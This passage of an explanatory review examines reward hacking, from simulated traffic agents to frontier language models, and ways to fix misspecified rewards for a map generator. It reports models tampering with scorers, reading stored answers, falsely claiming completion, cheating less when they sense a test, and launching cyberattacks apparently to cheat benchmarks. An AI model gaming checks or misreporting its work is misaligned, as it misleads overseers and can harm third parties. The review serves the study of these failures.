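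Krakovna and colleagues argue that better learning algorithms can make reward hacking worse. If the reward is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. The same inventiveness can be welcome, as when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move that became pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. The researchers know of no objective way to separate such moves from undesirable tricks. Their catalogue can't be used to estimate how common gaming is, because it includes only failures that people noticed.

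Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the argument about better algorithms. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. For these they wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, of three types:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy measures the right things but gives one of them too little weight.
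- **Ontological.** The proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, such as speed on the highway but not on local streets.

PlotMap's lake check would be an ontological fault, because it uses a biome between two places to stand for towns on opposite shores.

The researchers trained agents on each proxy and then measured the true reward. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as it fell.

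| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
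| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp instead, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example. This can earn more reward because it raises the average speed. Suppose twenty cars all slow to 18 metres per second for a merge, so their average speed is 18. If one car waits on the ramp and the other nineteen travel at 20, the average is 19, even though the waiting car never completes its trip.

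Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. A developer who tests a series of small agents and extends the trend may therefore get no warning about the next size up. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tabulated performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. Checking the proxy beforehand would not have helped much either, because it correlated strongly and positively with the true reward in most cases, including some where the agents went on to exploit it.

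The traffic results are the most convincing of the five failures. In the COVID and diabetes simulations, designer intent was hard to pin down, as it was in the map case, even with a formula for the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular, but a health official might well prefer it. In the diabetes simulation, the larger agents reduced the patient's risk further but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the lower risk saved. A patient short of money might object to this even if a doctor did not.

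Network size made no such difference with four of the nine proxies. In Riverraid, for instance, agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, and those with larger networks also earned more game points because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. With the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

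### Systems that can describe the intended solution

These agents had no general knowledge of boats, commuters or patients. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about all three and can usually explain what a user wants, so one might expect it to avoid literal-minded solutions, at least when the user's wishes are clear.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking by o3, an OpenAI model. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave o3 programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which it had interfered with the scoring or found the stored answers. An early version of o3 did something of this kind in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST and in about 30% of runs on another set, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

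METR then asked o3 whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its shortcuts acceptable. METR also added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
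| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, chance typically shifts a rate of 80% by about 9 points, so none of the instructions had a clear effect. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. PlotMap's agent is like the CoastRunners agent in this respect. Some versions of it received English sentences that may have carried some information about how people use "across", but training gave the agent no reason to use that information.

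PlotMap's agent and o3 both repeated behavior that could gain them nothing. PlotMap's agent kept moving places outward on a map with no constraints. In one of METR's programming tasks, o3 often tried to read stored answers that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but was unsure whether they were really cheating. Its evaluations give a model no reward, so METR treats cheating in them as a habit that earlier training had rewarded.

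### Rates in 2026

More recent tests give very different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower exploit rates in 13 somewhat older models. The tasks included searching logs, reconstructing damaged data and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution, but the models could also find shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers or a check that made-up results could pass. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 reached 11.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%.

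Where a model's reasoning was visible, 72% of the exploits included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. A model can therefore understand a task and still treat a shortcut as an ordinary way to finish it. A monitor that checks only for such statements would miss the other 28%.

Developers' own figures also vary with the test. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results for tasks that nobody can complete honestly:

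| Test | Instruction | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | None | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Do not hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Do not hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The instruction helped much more with Mythos Preview than it had with o3, though in the computer-use test Opus 4.6 hacked more often after receiving it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, ignore explicit constraints and falsely claim to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. These flags can also cover behaviour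 other than reward hacking.

Rare failures have also become more serious. Rogero describes cyberattacks that OpenAI models carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Learned cheating can also spread to other behaviour. Thaman cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained on many harmless examples of reward hacking then hacked rewards in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to any reward.

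### Does greater capability make it more likely?

Several results suggest that more capable AI systems are more prone to reward hacking. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, larger agents exploited proxies that smaller ones did not. Rogero's review cites a June 2026 test by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model evaluated in the same way. It also cites two comparisons of coding models in which the more capable ones generally cheated more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other.

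Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to a whole operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The researchers measured reward hacking as a gap:

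gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the more capable models had smaller gaps. The gap also tended to grow with program size, and among the worst tenth of runs it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

This measure can't always distinguish gaming from poor programming. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But an agent that builds two features in good faith and fails to make them work together also leaves a gap. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so capable models may owe part of their advantage to writing better software. The same ambiguity affects PlotMap, where a town in the wrong place can result from a loose check or from an agent that couldn't find the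 lake.

The conflicting results make more sense if capability helps a system both find shortcuts and do the task properly. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether honest work can earn the top score. Honest work can earn it in SpecBench, where a reference program passes every visible and hidden test, and stronger models did better there. In *ImpossibleBench*, one of the two comparisons that Rogero cites, models can pass only by cheating, and stronger models cheated more, except for Claude models. Honest work couldn't earn the top score on the highway either, because stopping the merging cars earned more than letting them in.

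This can't be the whole explanation, because an honest solution may exist but take a lot of work. In one of Thaman's log-search tasks, honest work takes about eight steps, and o3 found the precomputed answers in two. When Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, the typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though an increase as small as the latter could be chance in a single model. More capable models find a given task easier, but people also tend to give them harder tasks.

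Training also affects how often models exploit shortcuts, perhaps more than capability does. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the two highest success rates in Thaman's comparison, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same initial training on text. V3's later training consisted mainly of imitating examples, and it exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero's later training used reinforcement learning, and it exploited them 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

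A low measured rate of reward hacking can also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark with planted shortcuts, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the benchmark's tasks, adding a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that tests with planted shortcuts may now make the newest models look more honest than they are elsewhere.

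### What a small map can show

PlotMap's agent is among the weakest of the agents compared here. Its drift towards the edge appeared early and probably needed little skill, whereas in the highway case only the larger networks found the exploit. The map case is therefore poor evidence that stronger agents exploit rewards more.

Pan and colleagues' method could show whether a stronger agent would still send the towns to the edge. Researchers could train a series of PlotMap agents with larger networks and sharper map images, and record how far the towns end up from the water. If the distance shrank as the agents improved, the edge layouts would have been mainly a way to compensate for perceiving the map poorly. If the stronger agents passed nearly every time and still left the towns at the edge, lack of skill could not explain the layouts.

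The map has practical advantages for studying reward hacking. Anyone can see that a town is far from the lake, whereas METR's reviewers sometimes needed expert knowledge and a careful reading of the code to tell a clever optimisation from a cheat. A language model with access to the files can sometimes alter the program that scores it, but the map agent can't. If a bad layout gets a full score, the check must therefore have left something out.

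The map case provides little evidence about systems that understand what the designer wants and take the shortcut anyway. Nobody can ask PlotMap's agent whether a storyteller would accept its layout. A language model that placed the towns by writing coordinates could answer that question, and researchers could show it the code for the lake check in half of the trials to test whether seeing the code makes it take the shortcut more often. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring function there. The tasks would need enough other constraints to make the shore an awkward place for a town, or the model would have little reason to put it anywhere else.

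## Can a better-written reward close the gap?

Wang and colleagues wrote PlotMap's heuristic functions by hand and acknowledge that it is hard to make such functions reflect designers' preferences. A stricter test for "across" would stop edge layouts from earning the full score, but somebody has to notice the fault first and write a test that doesn't create new loopholes. A language model might be able to do both, since it can write code and has been trained on many descriptions of towns beside lakes.

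### How a language model revises a reward

Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *PCGRLLM*, tested this idea on dungeon levels of 16 by 16 tiles. As in PCGRL, an agent changes one tile at a time and earns a reward for each step. The designer provides only a short story. In one example, the player has to get a key and escape through a door, and meets bats when fetching the key. Each round then has six steps:

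1. The language model receives the story, a description of the game and an empty reward function, and writes the code. Baek and colleagues withhold the size of the level so that the model can't write code for one particular size.
2. A program tries the function on an agent that makes random changes. It reports the average reward, the spread and the share of zeros, and the model adjusts the weights without changing the logic. They repeat this five times.
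3. A new agent trains on the function for 50 million steps.
4. The trained agent builds levels, and a coded check scores 30 of them from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the story.
5. The model examines some levels together with the reward code, picks one problem and proposes a change.
6. The program stores the function, the feedback and the score, and chooses a stored function for the model to revise in the next round.

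A full run has six rounds, or 300 million steps of training. PlotMap's agents had at most 2 million steps on the 10,000 tasks.

Baek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which function the language model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, would revise next. The chain variant always takes the latest function, even if it scored worse than the one before. The tree variant returns to the function with the best score, unless the model has already revised that one twice. The graph variant does the same but also shows the model the two best functions so far.

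The model's code can have the same kind of fault as PlotMap's lake check. One published example includes a bonus for a "balanced distribution" of monster types, but the code awards it whenever no type has more than three monsters. A dungeon whose only monsters are three bats therefore counts as balanced, and so does one with no monsters. Another bonus rewards short straight-line distances from the player to the key and from the key to the door, regardless of walls in between.

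The feedback step can identify a problem without solving it. In another published example, the model describes some keys as hard to reach and adds a reward for placing keys and doors sensibly. The new line calls `evaluate_placement`, a function that the model labels as hypothetical and does not define.

### How well the revised rewards worked

Two of the four test scenarios require the player to meet certain monsters. The other two require a key the player can reach and at least one locked door separating the player from a treasure, so they are the closest match to "a lake separates the two towns". The table gives average scores over five runs.

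| Scenario | Chain | Tree | Graph | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (monsters) | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| 2 (monsters) | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.249 | 0.369 |
| 3 (locked door) | 0.793 | 0.413 | 0.873 | 0.007 |
| 4 (locked door) | 0.067 | 0.573 | 0.467 | 0.033 |

The human-written rewards almost never led to a playable level in the door scenarios, where the best variants reached 0.873 and 0.573. In scenario 1, the human-written rewards had a perfect average, while the best variant reached only 0.144. Baek and colleagues suggest that people are better at balancing several goals and that language models express spatial structure more easily.

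That explanation is plausible but untested. The near-zero human scores may reflect these particular reward functions more than a limit of human ability, since Khalifa and colleagues' hand-written reward for Zelda levels already measured the path to the key and then to the door. People may also need several attempts. The human scores listed for single attempts are lower, including 0.053 in scenario 1, which suggests that the perfect score came after revision.

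The graph variant scores about the same as the human-written rewards on Baek and colleagues' normalised average (0.420 against 0.422), but higher on a plain average of the scores in the table (0.415 against 0.352). Neither average is much help to a designer with one particular story, because each combines near-perfect results with near-total failures.

Results also varied greatly between runs of the same variant. In scenario 3, the tree variant's five runs had an average score of 0.413 and a standard deviation of 0.536. Because scores range from 0 to 1, two runs must have succeeded almost completely and the other three must have achieved almost nothing.

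Baek and colleagues repeated the tests with Meta's Llama 3.2, an open-weight model. The simple chain did best, with a normalised average of 0.598, so the graph variant's lead doesn't hold for every model. Llama beat the human-written reward in scenario 2, by 0.651 to 0.369, but reached only 0.293 in scenario 1 with the full method. Much stronger models are available now, and we can't tell from these scores how well they would do.

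Feedback about the actual levels seems to help, though not always. Over six rounds, it raised the graph variant's average from 0.009 to 0.427, though part of that gain is recovery from a very bad start. General advice that didn't refer to the levels raised the average from 0.301 to 0.398, and without feedback it fell from 0.380 to 0.287. In the chain variant, general advice ended higher than feedback about the levels, at 0.365 against 0.284. Showing the model pictures of the levels instead of text made almost no difference.

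### The check that guides the search

The tree and graph variants depend on the coded check to select which reward function to revise. Somebody has to write that check for every new kind of story, which is much of the work the method is meant to save.

Baek and colleagues therefore tried letting the language model score the levels itself. It looked at ten levels for each scenario and gave a score from 0 to 1.

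| Variant | Source of the score | Before feedback | After feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Coded check | 0.001 | 0.163 | +0.162 |
| Graph | Coded check | 0.053 | 0.142 | +0.090 |
| Tree | Language model | 0.261 | 0.050 | −0.211 |
| Graph | Language model | 0.125 | 0.069 | −0.056 |

The search's results got worse when the model judged its own levels, and Baek and colleagues conclude that inaccurate scores misdirected the search. But the starting scores also differ a lot between self-judging and the coded check, although the source of the score shouldn't matter before the search begins. Some of the fall may therefore be due to a starting score that was high by chance. Still, the coded check also led to better final scores.

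That check is itself literal. It finds a route from the player to a key and then to the door, and counts the player as meeting any monster in the five-by-five-tile square around each point on the route. The published algorithm doesn't test for walls, so a bat sealed in a chamber next to the corridor apparently counts.

The check also counts a bat between the key and the door, although in the story the player meets the bats while fetching the key. If a level has several usable keys, the check combines the monsters near all the routes, even though a player would take only one.

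A level can easily pass by accident. The band around a straight route across the middle covers 80 tiles, or 31% of the dungeon. If a program placed three bats at random, at least one would be in that band about two thirds of the time.

It is also unclear whether unwanted monsters lower the score. Baek and colleagues give this formula:

score = number of required monster types that the player meets / number of required monster types

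If the story asks only for bats and the player meets bats and scorpions, the formula gives a score of 1. The worked example gives 0.67 for the same case, apparently because the level correctly includes bats and omits spiders but wrongly includes scorpions. Under the formula, a generator could score 1 by putting every kind of monster beside the route. Under the worked example's method, a level with no monsters could score 0.67 because it correctly omits spiders and scorpions, unless another rule excluded it.

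A program can check much more precisely whether a locked door separates the player from the treasure. It does if every route between them passes through the door, so the program can treat the door as a wall and search for another route. A lake in open country would fail such a test, because people can walk around it. The score of 0.873 in scenario 3 is therefore weak evidence that the same method could produce a good reward for the lake constraint.

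In PlotMap, the language model could correct the lake check by adding a term for the towns' distance from the water, if it detected the towns at the edge. But if the program still used the original check to compare reward functions, the comparison would not favor the corrected one, because edge layouts already get the maximum score. The program might even discard the correction, because towns on the shore are harder to arrange and an agent trained on the stricter reward could pass the old check less often.

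Even a good correction to the training reward alone would leave part of the problem unsolved. Nearly half the constraints in the tasks would still be "across" constraints, and the agent would still have to find the lake in a very coarse image.

### Common mistakes and early warnings

Newer work with stronger models suggests that much of the benefit of revision may come from telling the model in advance what usually goes wrong. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write extra rewards for agents that have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in small grid games. These agents play levels instead of designing them, but the reward code has similar faults.

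Two mistakes kept recurring. Some reward functions gave so many small bonuses that an agent could collect reward without finishing the game, and others misread the information the game provided. After brief training, a program raised a warning if the average reward exceeded 0.5 but the agent finished fewer than 20% of its games. The language model then revised the code.

In one game, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% with the revised ones. In another, revision raised the rate from 31.2% to 86.7%. In a third game, which involved avoiding lava, both versions of the extra rewards lowered the success rate, from 64.4% without them to 38.2% with the model's first attempt and 54.4% after revision.

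In those comparisons, the first attempts came from a prompt with less guidance. Wang, Tang and colleagues then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two games each, giving each model the full description of the game and the list of common mistakes from the start. The effect of revision varied by game and model, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing four reward functions and choosing among them was competitive with revision on the same training budget.

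The warning works because success in these games can be judged without the reward, by whether the agent reaches the goal. PlotMap has no such measure, so its agent could place both towns at the edge without setting off a warning.

There is also a well-known way to give an agent hints without changing which policy is best. Each hint has to take this form:

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here Φ is a score for a state, *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after an action, and *γ* is the discount per step. Φ has to be zero once an episode ends. In PlotMap, Φ could rise as two towns approach opposite shores of the lake, which might help the agent learn where the lake is. But a layout with the towns at the edge would still be as good as one with them on the shore, because such hints don't change the original goal.

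### Limiting the agent to patterns from human-made maps

A designer can also keep a simple reward and restrict the actions an agent can use to earn it. Bhaumik and colleagues did this in their Lode Runner generator with Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that cuts human-made levels into patches of 3 by 3 tiles and records which patches can be next to each other.

The generator starts with an empty level where any patch can go anywhere. At each step, the algorithm selects the place with the fewest remaining options, and the agent chooses one of the patches that fit there. The algorithm then rules out patches elsewhere that no longer fit. If a place runs out of options, the attempt ends and the agent gets a reward of −20.

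Under this restriction, the agent can't choose a patch that doesn't fit, whereas a large enough reward for reachable gold could outweigh a penalty for ugly levels.

Judged by the simplified check, the best combination of the agent and the pattern algorithm made mostly playable levels, which neither could do alone. It learned from three similar human-made levels and ignored any patch that appeared only once, which cut the number of patches from 645 to 177. As a result, the levels it made were less varied.

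Levels in very different styles were harder to learn from. Patches from one style rarely fit next to patches from another, so more attempts ended with no options left. The agents also tended to continue in one style instead of mixing styles.

PlotMap could use a similar restriction, learned from the terrain that usually surrounds towns in human-made maps. It could prevent the agent from leaving towns in the open sea or the middle of a lake, and would probably keep many away from the border. The restriction would have to apply only to final positions, because facilities move in small steps and may have to cross water on the way.

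Small patches wouldn't show whether two towns are on opposite shores of the same lake, on the same shore, or on different lakes. Human-made maps have many towns by the sea, and PlotMap's maps have ocean all around the land. The agent could move two towns to opposite coasts, where their surroundings would look natural, and still pass the lake check because of a small lake far inland. Matching local patterns would make the edge layouts look better, but they still wouldn't fit the story.

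### Requirements instead of weights

A reward function often has to combine several of a designer's requirements. A common method is to subtract a penalty for each violation, but somebody has to decide how large each penalty should be. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) show how difficult this is in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They did the work at La Forge, a research lab at the games company Ubisoft, to help designers control computer-run characters.

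In the test game, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and, 99% of the time, staying out of lava and not running out of energy. The researchers tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement and trained a separate agent for every combination. When only the marker and lava requirements applied, 2 of the 49 agents met both and performed well on the main task. When all three applied, none of the 343 agents met them all and performed well on the main task.

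Roy and colleagues therefore let the designer state how often each event may happen and leave the weights to the training program. The program tries to find a policy that maximises:

*J* − *λ*₁(*f*₁ − *d*₁) − *λ*₂(*f*₂ − *d*₂) − …

*J* is the average total reward for the main task, *f* is how often an unwanted event happens, *d* is the designer's limit and *λ* is the weight. Suppose the limit for lava is 1% and the character spends 5% of its time in lava. The program raises the weight for lava until the character avoids it, and lowers the weight once the character is safely under the limit.

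Each test gives only a yes or no, so the limits are percentages that a designer can understand. Roy and colleagues chose this form partly because more complicated measures might again lead to unexpected behaviour.

When given five requirements at once, the agent met them all but failed at its main task of reaching the goal. The researchers solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. They also used the weight on that requirement to strengthen the main reward, which included small rewards for getting closer to the goal. The agent then met all the requirements and reached the goal. The method also worked with four requirements in a much larger game world, although training took up to 50 million steps.

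For PlotMap, this approach would address a fault in the reward, which averages over constraints and so can hide one clear failure among many passes. The program would set a limit on failures for each type of constraint and give more weight to any type that exceeded it. This might help with rare requirements, such as two places being close together, and so weaken the tendency to move everything outward.

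Requiring 99% of layouts to pass wouldn't correct the lake check. If the check only tests whether a lake lies between two towns, the agent gets better at passing the wrong test. Lava is easier to handle because a character either stands in it or doesn't, and this is exactly what the designer cares about.

A better-written reward may raise an agent's average success rate without making it reliable on every map. An agent can meet a lake constraint in 99% of layouts and still fail every time on one unusual map, which may be the one the designer wants to use.

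An agent that can't find the lake might never reach the limit. Roy and colleagues simulated an impossible requirement by telling a character never to touch the ground. The weight on this requirement kept growing until training collapsed. They then changed the formula to keep the weights within bounds, which made training stable even though the requirement was still impossible to meet.

A designer could add "both towns are near the water" as a separate requirement, which would address the edge layouts directly if the agent could learn to meet it. Requirements that only describe the symptom are easier to meet but less useful. For example, in *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021) gave a maze generator a target number of separate regions, and it met the target with a checkerboard of isolated tiles.

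A limit on towns at the edge of the map could fail in the same way. A strip one tenth of the map's width along all four sides covers 36% of the area, so a designer might allow at most 36% of towns there, the share expected from random placement. The agent could comply by placing towns along the strip's inner edge. On the invented map with the round lake, towns at (1, 5) and (9, 5) would satisfy the limit, and each would still be 2 units from the water.

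## Can the machine learn what designers want from the designers?

A designer who can't write a formula for "across the lake" can still choose the better of two maps. Wang and colleagues suggest training a model on such choices, because the model might reflect designers' intent more accurately than hand-written functions do, but they did not test this on PlotMap. Other researchers have tried this and several other ways of learning intent from people on robots, language models and game levels.

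### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Three processes ran side by side:

- The agent acted, and a standard training algorithm improved its policy. The reward came from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people will prefer.
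- People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them.
- The program adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

For PlotMap, people would compare pairs of layouts. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the model's scores for layouts A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

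P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Training adjusts the network to reduce −ln P for the choices people made.

PlotMap's check gives full marks to both the shore layout and the edge layout on the invented map with the round lake. Suppose the new model also starts by scoring both layouts the same, at 0, so P is 50% and −ln P is 0.69. A designer then picks the shore layout. If training raises its score to 0.5 and lowers the edge layout's to −0.5, the model gives the designer's choice a probability of 73%, and −ln P falls to 0.31. If nine out of ten designers prefer the shore layout, its best-fitting score is about 2.2 higher than the edge layout's. An agent trained on this model would get more reward for the shore layout than for the edge layout.

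A single comparison doesn't show why the designer chose the shore layout. The towns are nearer the water, but they are also nearer each other and farther from the border. A model that gave higher scores to layouts with the towns close together would fit the choice equally well, and an agent could exploit it by putting both towns on the same shore. Designers would also have to compare the shore layout with that one.

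PlotMap would also have to stop ending episodes at the first layout that passes the hand-written checks. Otherwise, an agent that passed the checks with the towns at the edge would have no chance to move them back to the shore. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks because they can reveal part of the goal without human feedback.

The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500. People typically answered in three to five seconds, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers also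 spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

PlotMap has nine "across" relations, one for each biome. Making 700 comparisons for each would take people between five and nine hours. The model might need fewer comparisons if what it learned about lakes also applied to oceans, but designers might need more than five seconds to judge a map. Most of the raters in the 2017 experiments were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method captures professional designers' judgment.

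### Failures that look like success

OpenAI also describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the human raters, and their choices rewarded the trick. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

This trick can't work on a map seen from above, but designers could still miss faults that are hard to see in a picture, such as a very long walk between two towns.

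The choice of comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies went on endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

Early feedback would be especially uninformative for the lake constraint. On the invented map, only about one in 200 random pairs of towns would pass the stricter shore check. If designers made 700 comparisons between random layouts, only about seven of the 1,400 layouts would look like what they wanted. Adding some hand-made shore layouts would help.

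Even an accurate reward model can encourage a particular kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward model called Robometer to train a robot to open the middle drawer of several. Robometer uses eight video frames to estimate the probability that the robot has followed its instruction. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

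| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The same thing happened on a physical robot, where training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have thought the training had worked.

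Most failed attempts made little progress and got low scores. Opening the wrong drawer scored much higher, so training turned some of the failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer openings. Edge layouts could spread in the same way, even without scoring higher than shore layouts, if they mostly replace layouts that fail altogether. A preference model that scored edge layouts slightly below shore layouts but far above failures might still encourage an agent that has trouble finding the lake to go to the edge.

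Luo and colleagues can test for this before training, because their rule needs only the scores of the untrained robot's attempts. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements the robot would exploit. For PlotMap, researchers could score a batch of layouts from an untrained agent and check whether edge layouts scored higher than the layouts they would replace.

In the table's corrected images, every object that the instruction doesn't mention is back in its starting position, so opening the wrong drawer earns no extra reward. This correction requires no human labels, but it does require a program that can redraw the scene.

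### How far to trust a learned reward

The longer an agent trains on a learned reward, the more chances it has to find the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores.

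The true score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started. The gain in true score fitted these formulas:

- *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* *d*), when a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score;
- *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), when reinforcement learning trains the system on the learned score.

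The values of *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. In an invented example using the first formula, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero when *d* = 10.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance at predicting choices. Christiano and colleagues' robots needed only 700 comparisons, probably because speed and posture are much easier to judge than written answers. A map with two towns and a lake may be closer to the robot tasks than to written answers.

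More comparisons help, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

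Their theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. But moving a town slightly along the shore hardly changes a map layout's quality, so designers might need to make fewer comparisons than the theory suggests. The experiments again used a large model's choices in place of human ones.

The same rise and fall can occur when an AI judge marks answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way on medical and science questions, while a stronger judge periodically marked their answers to separate test questions. In the main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

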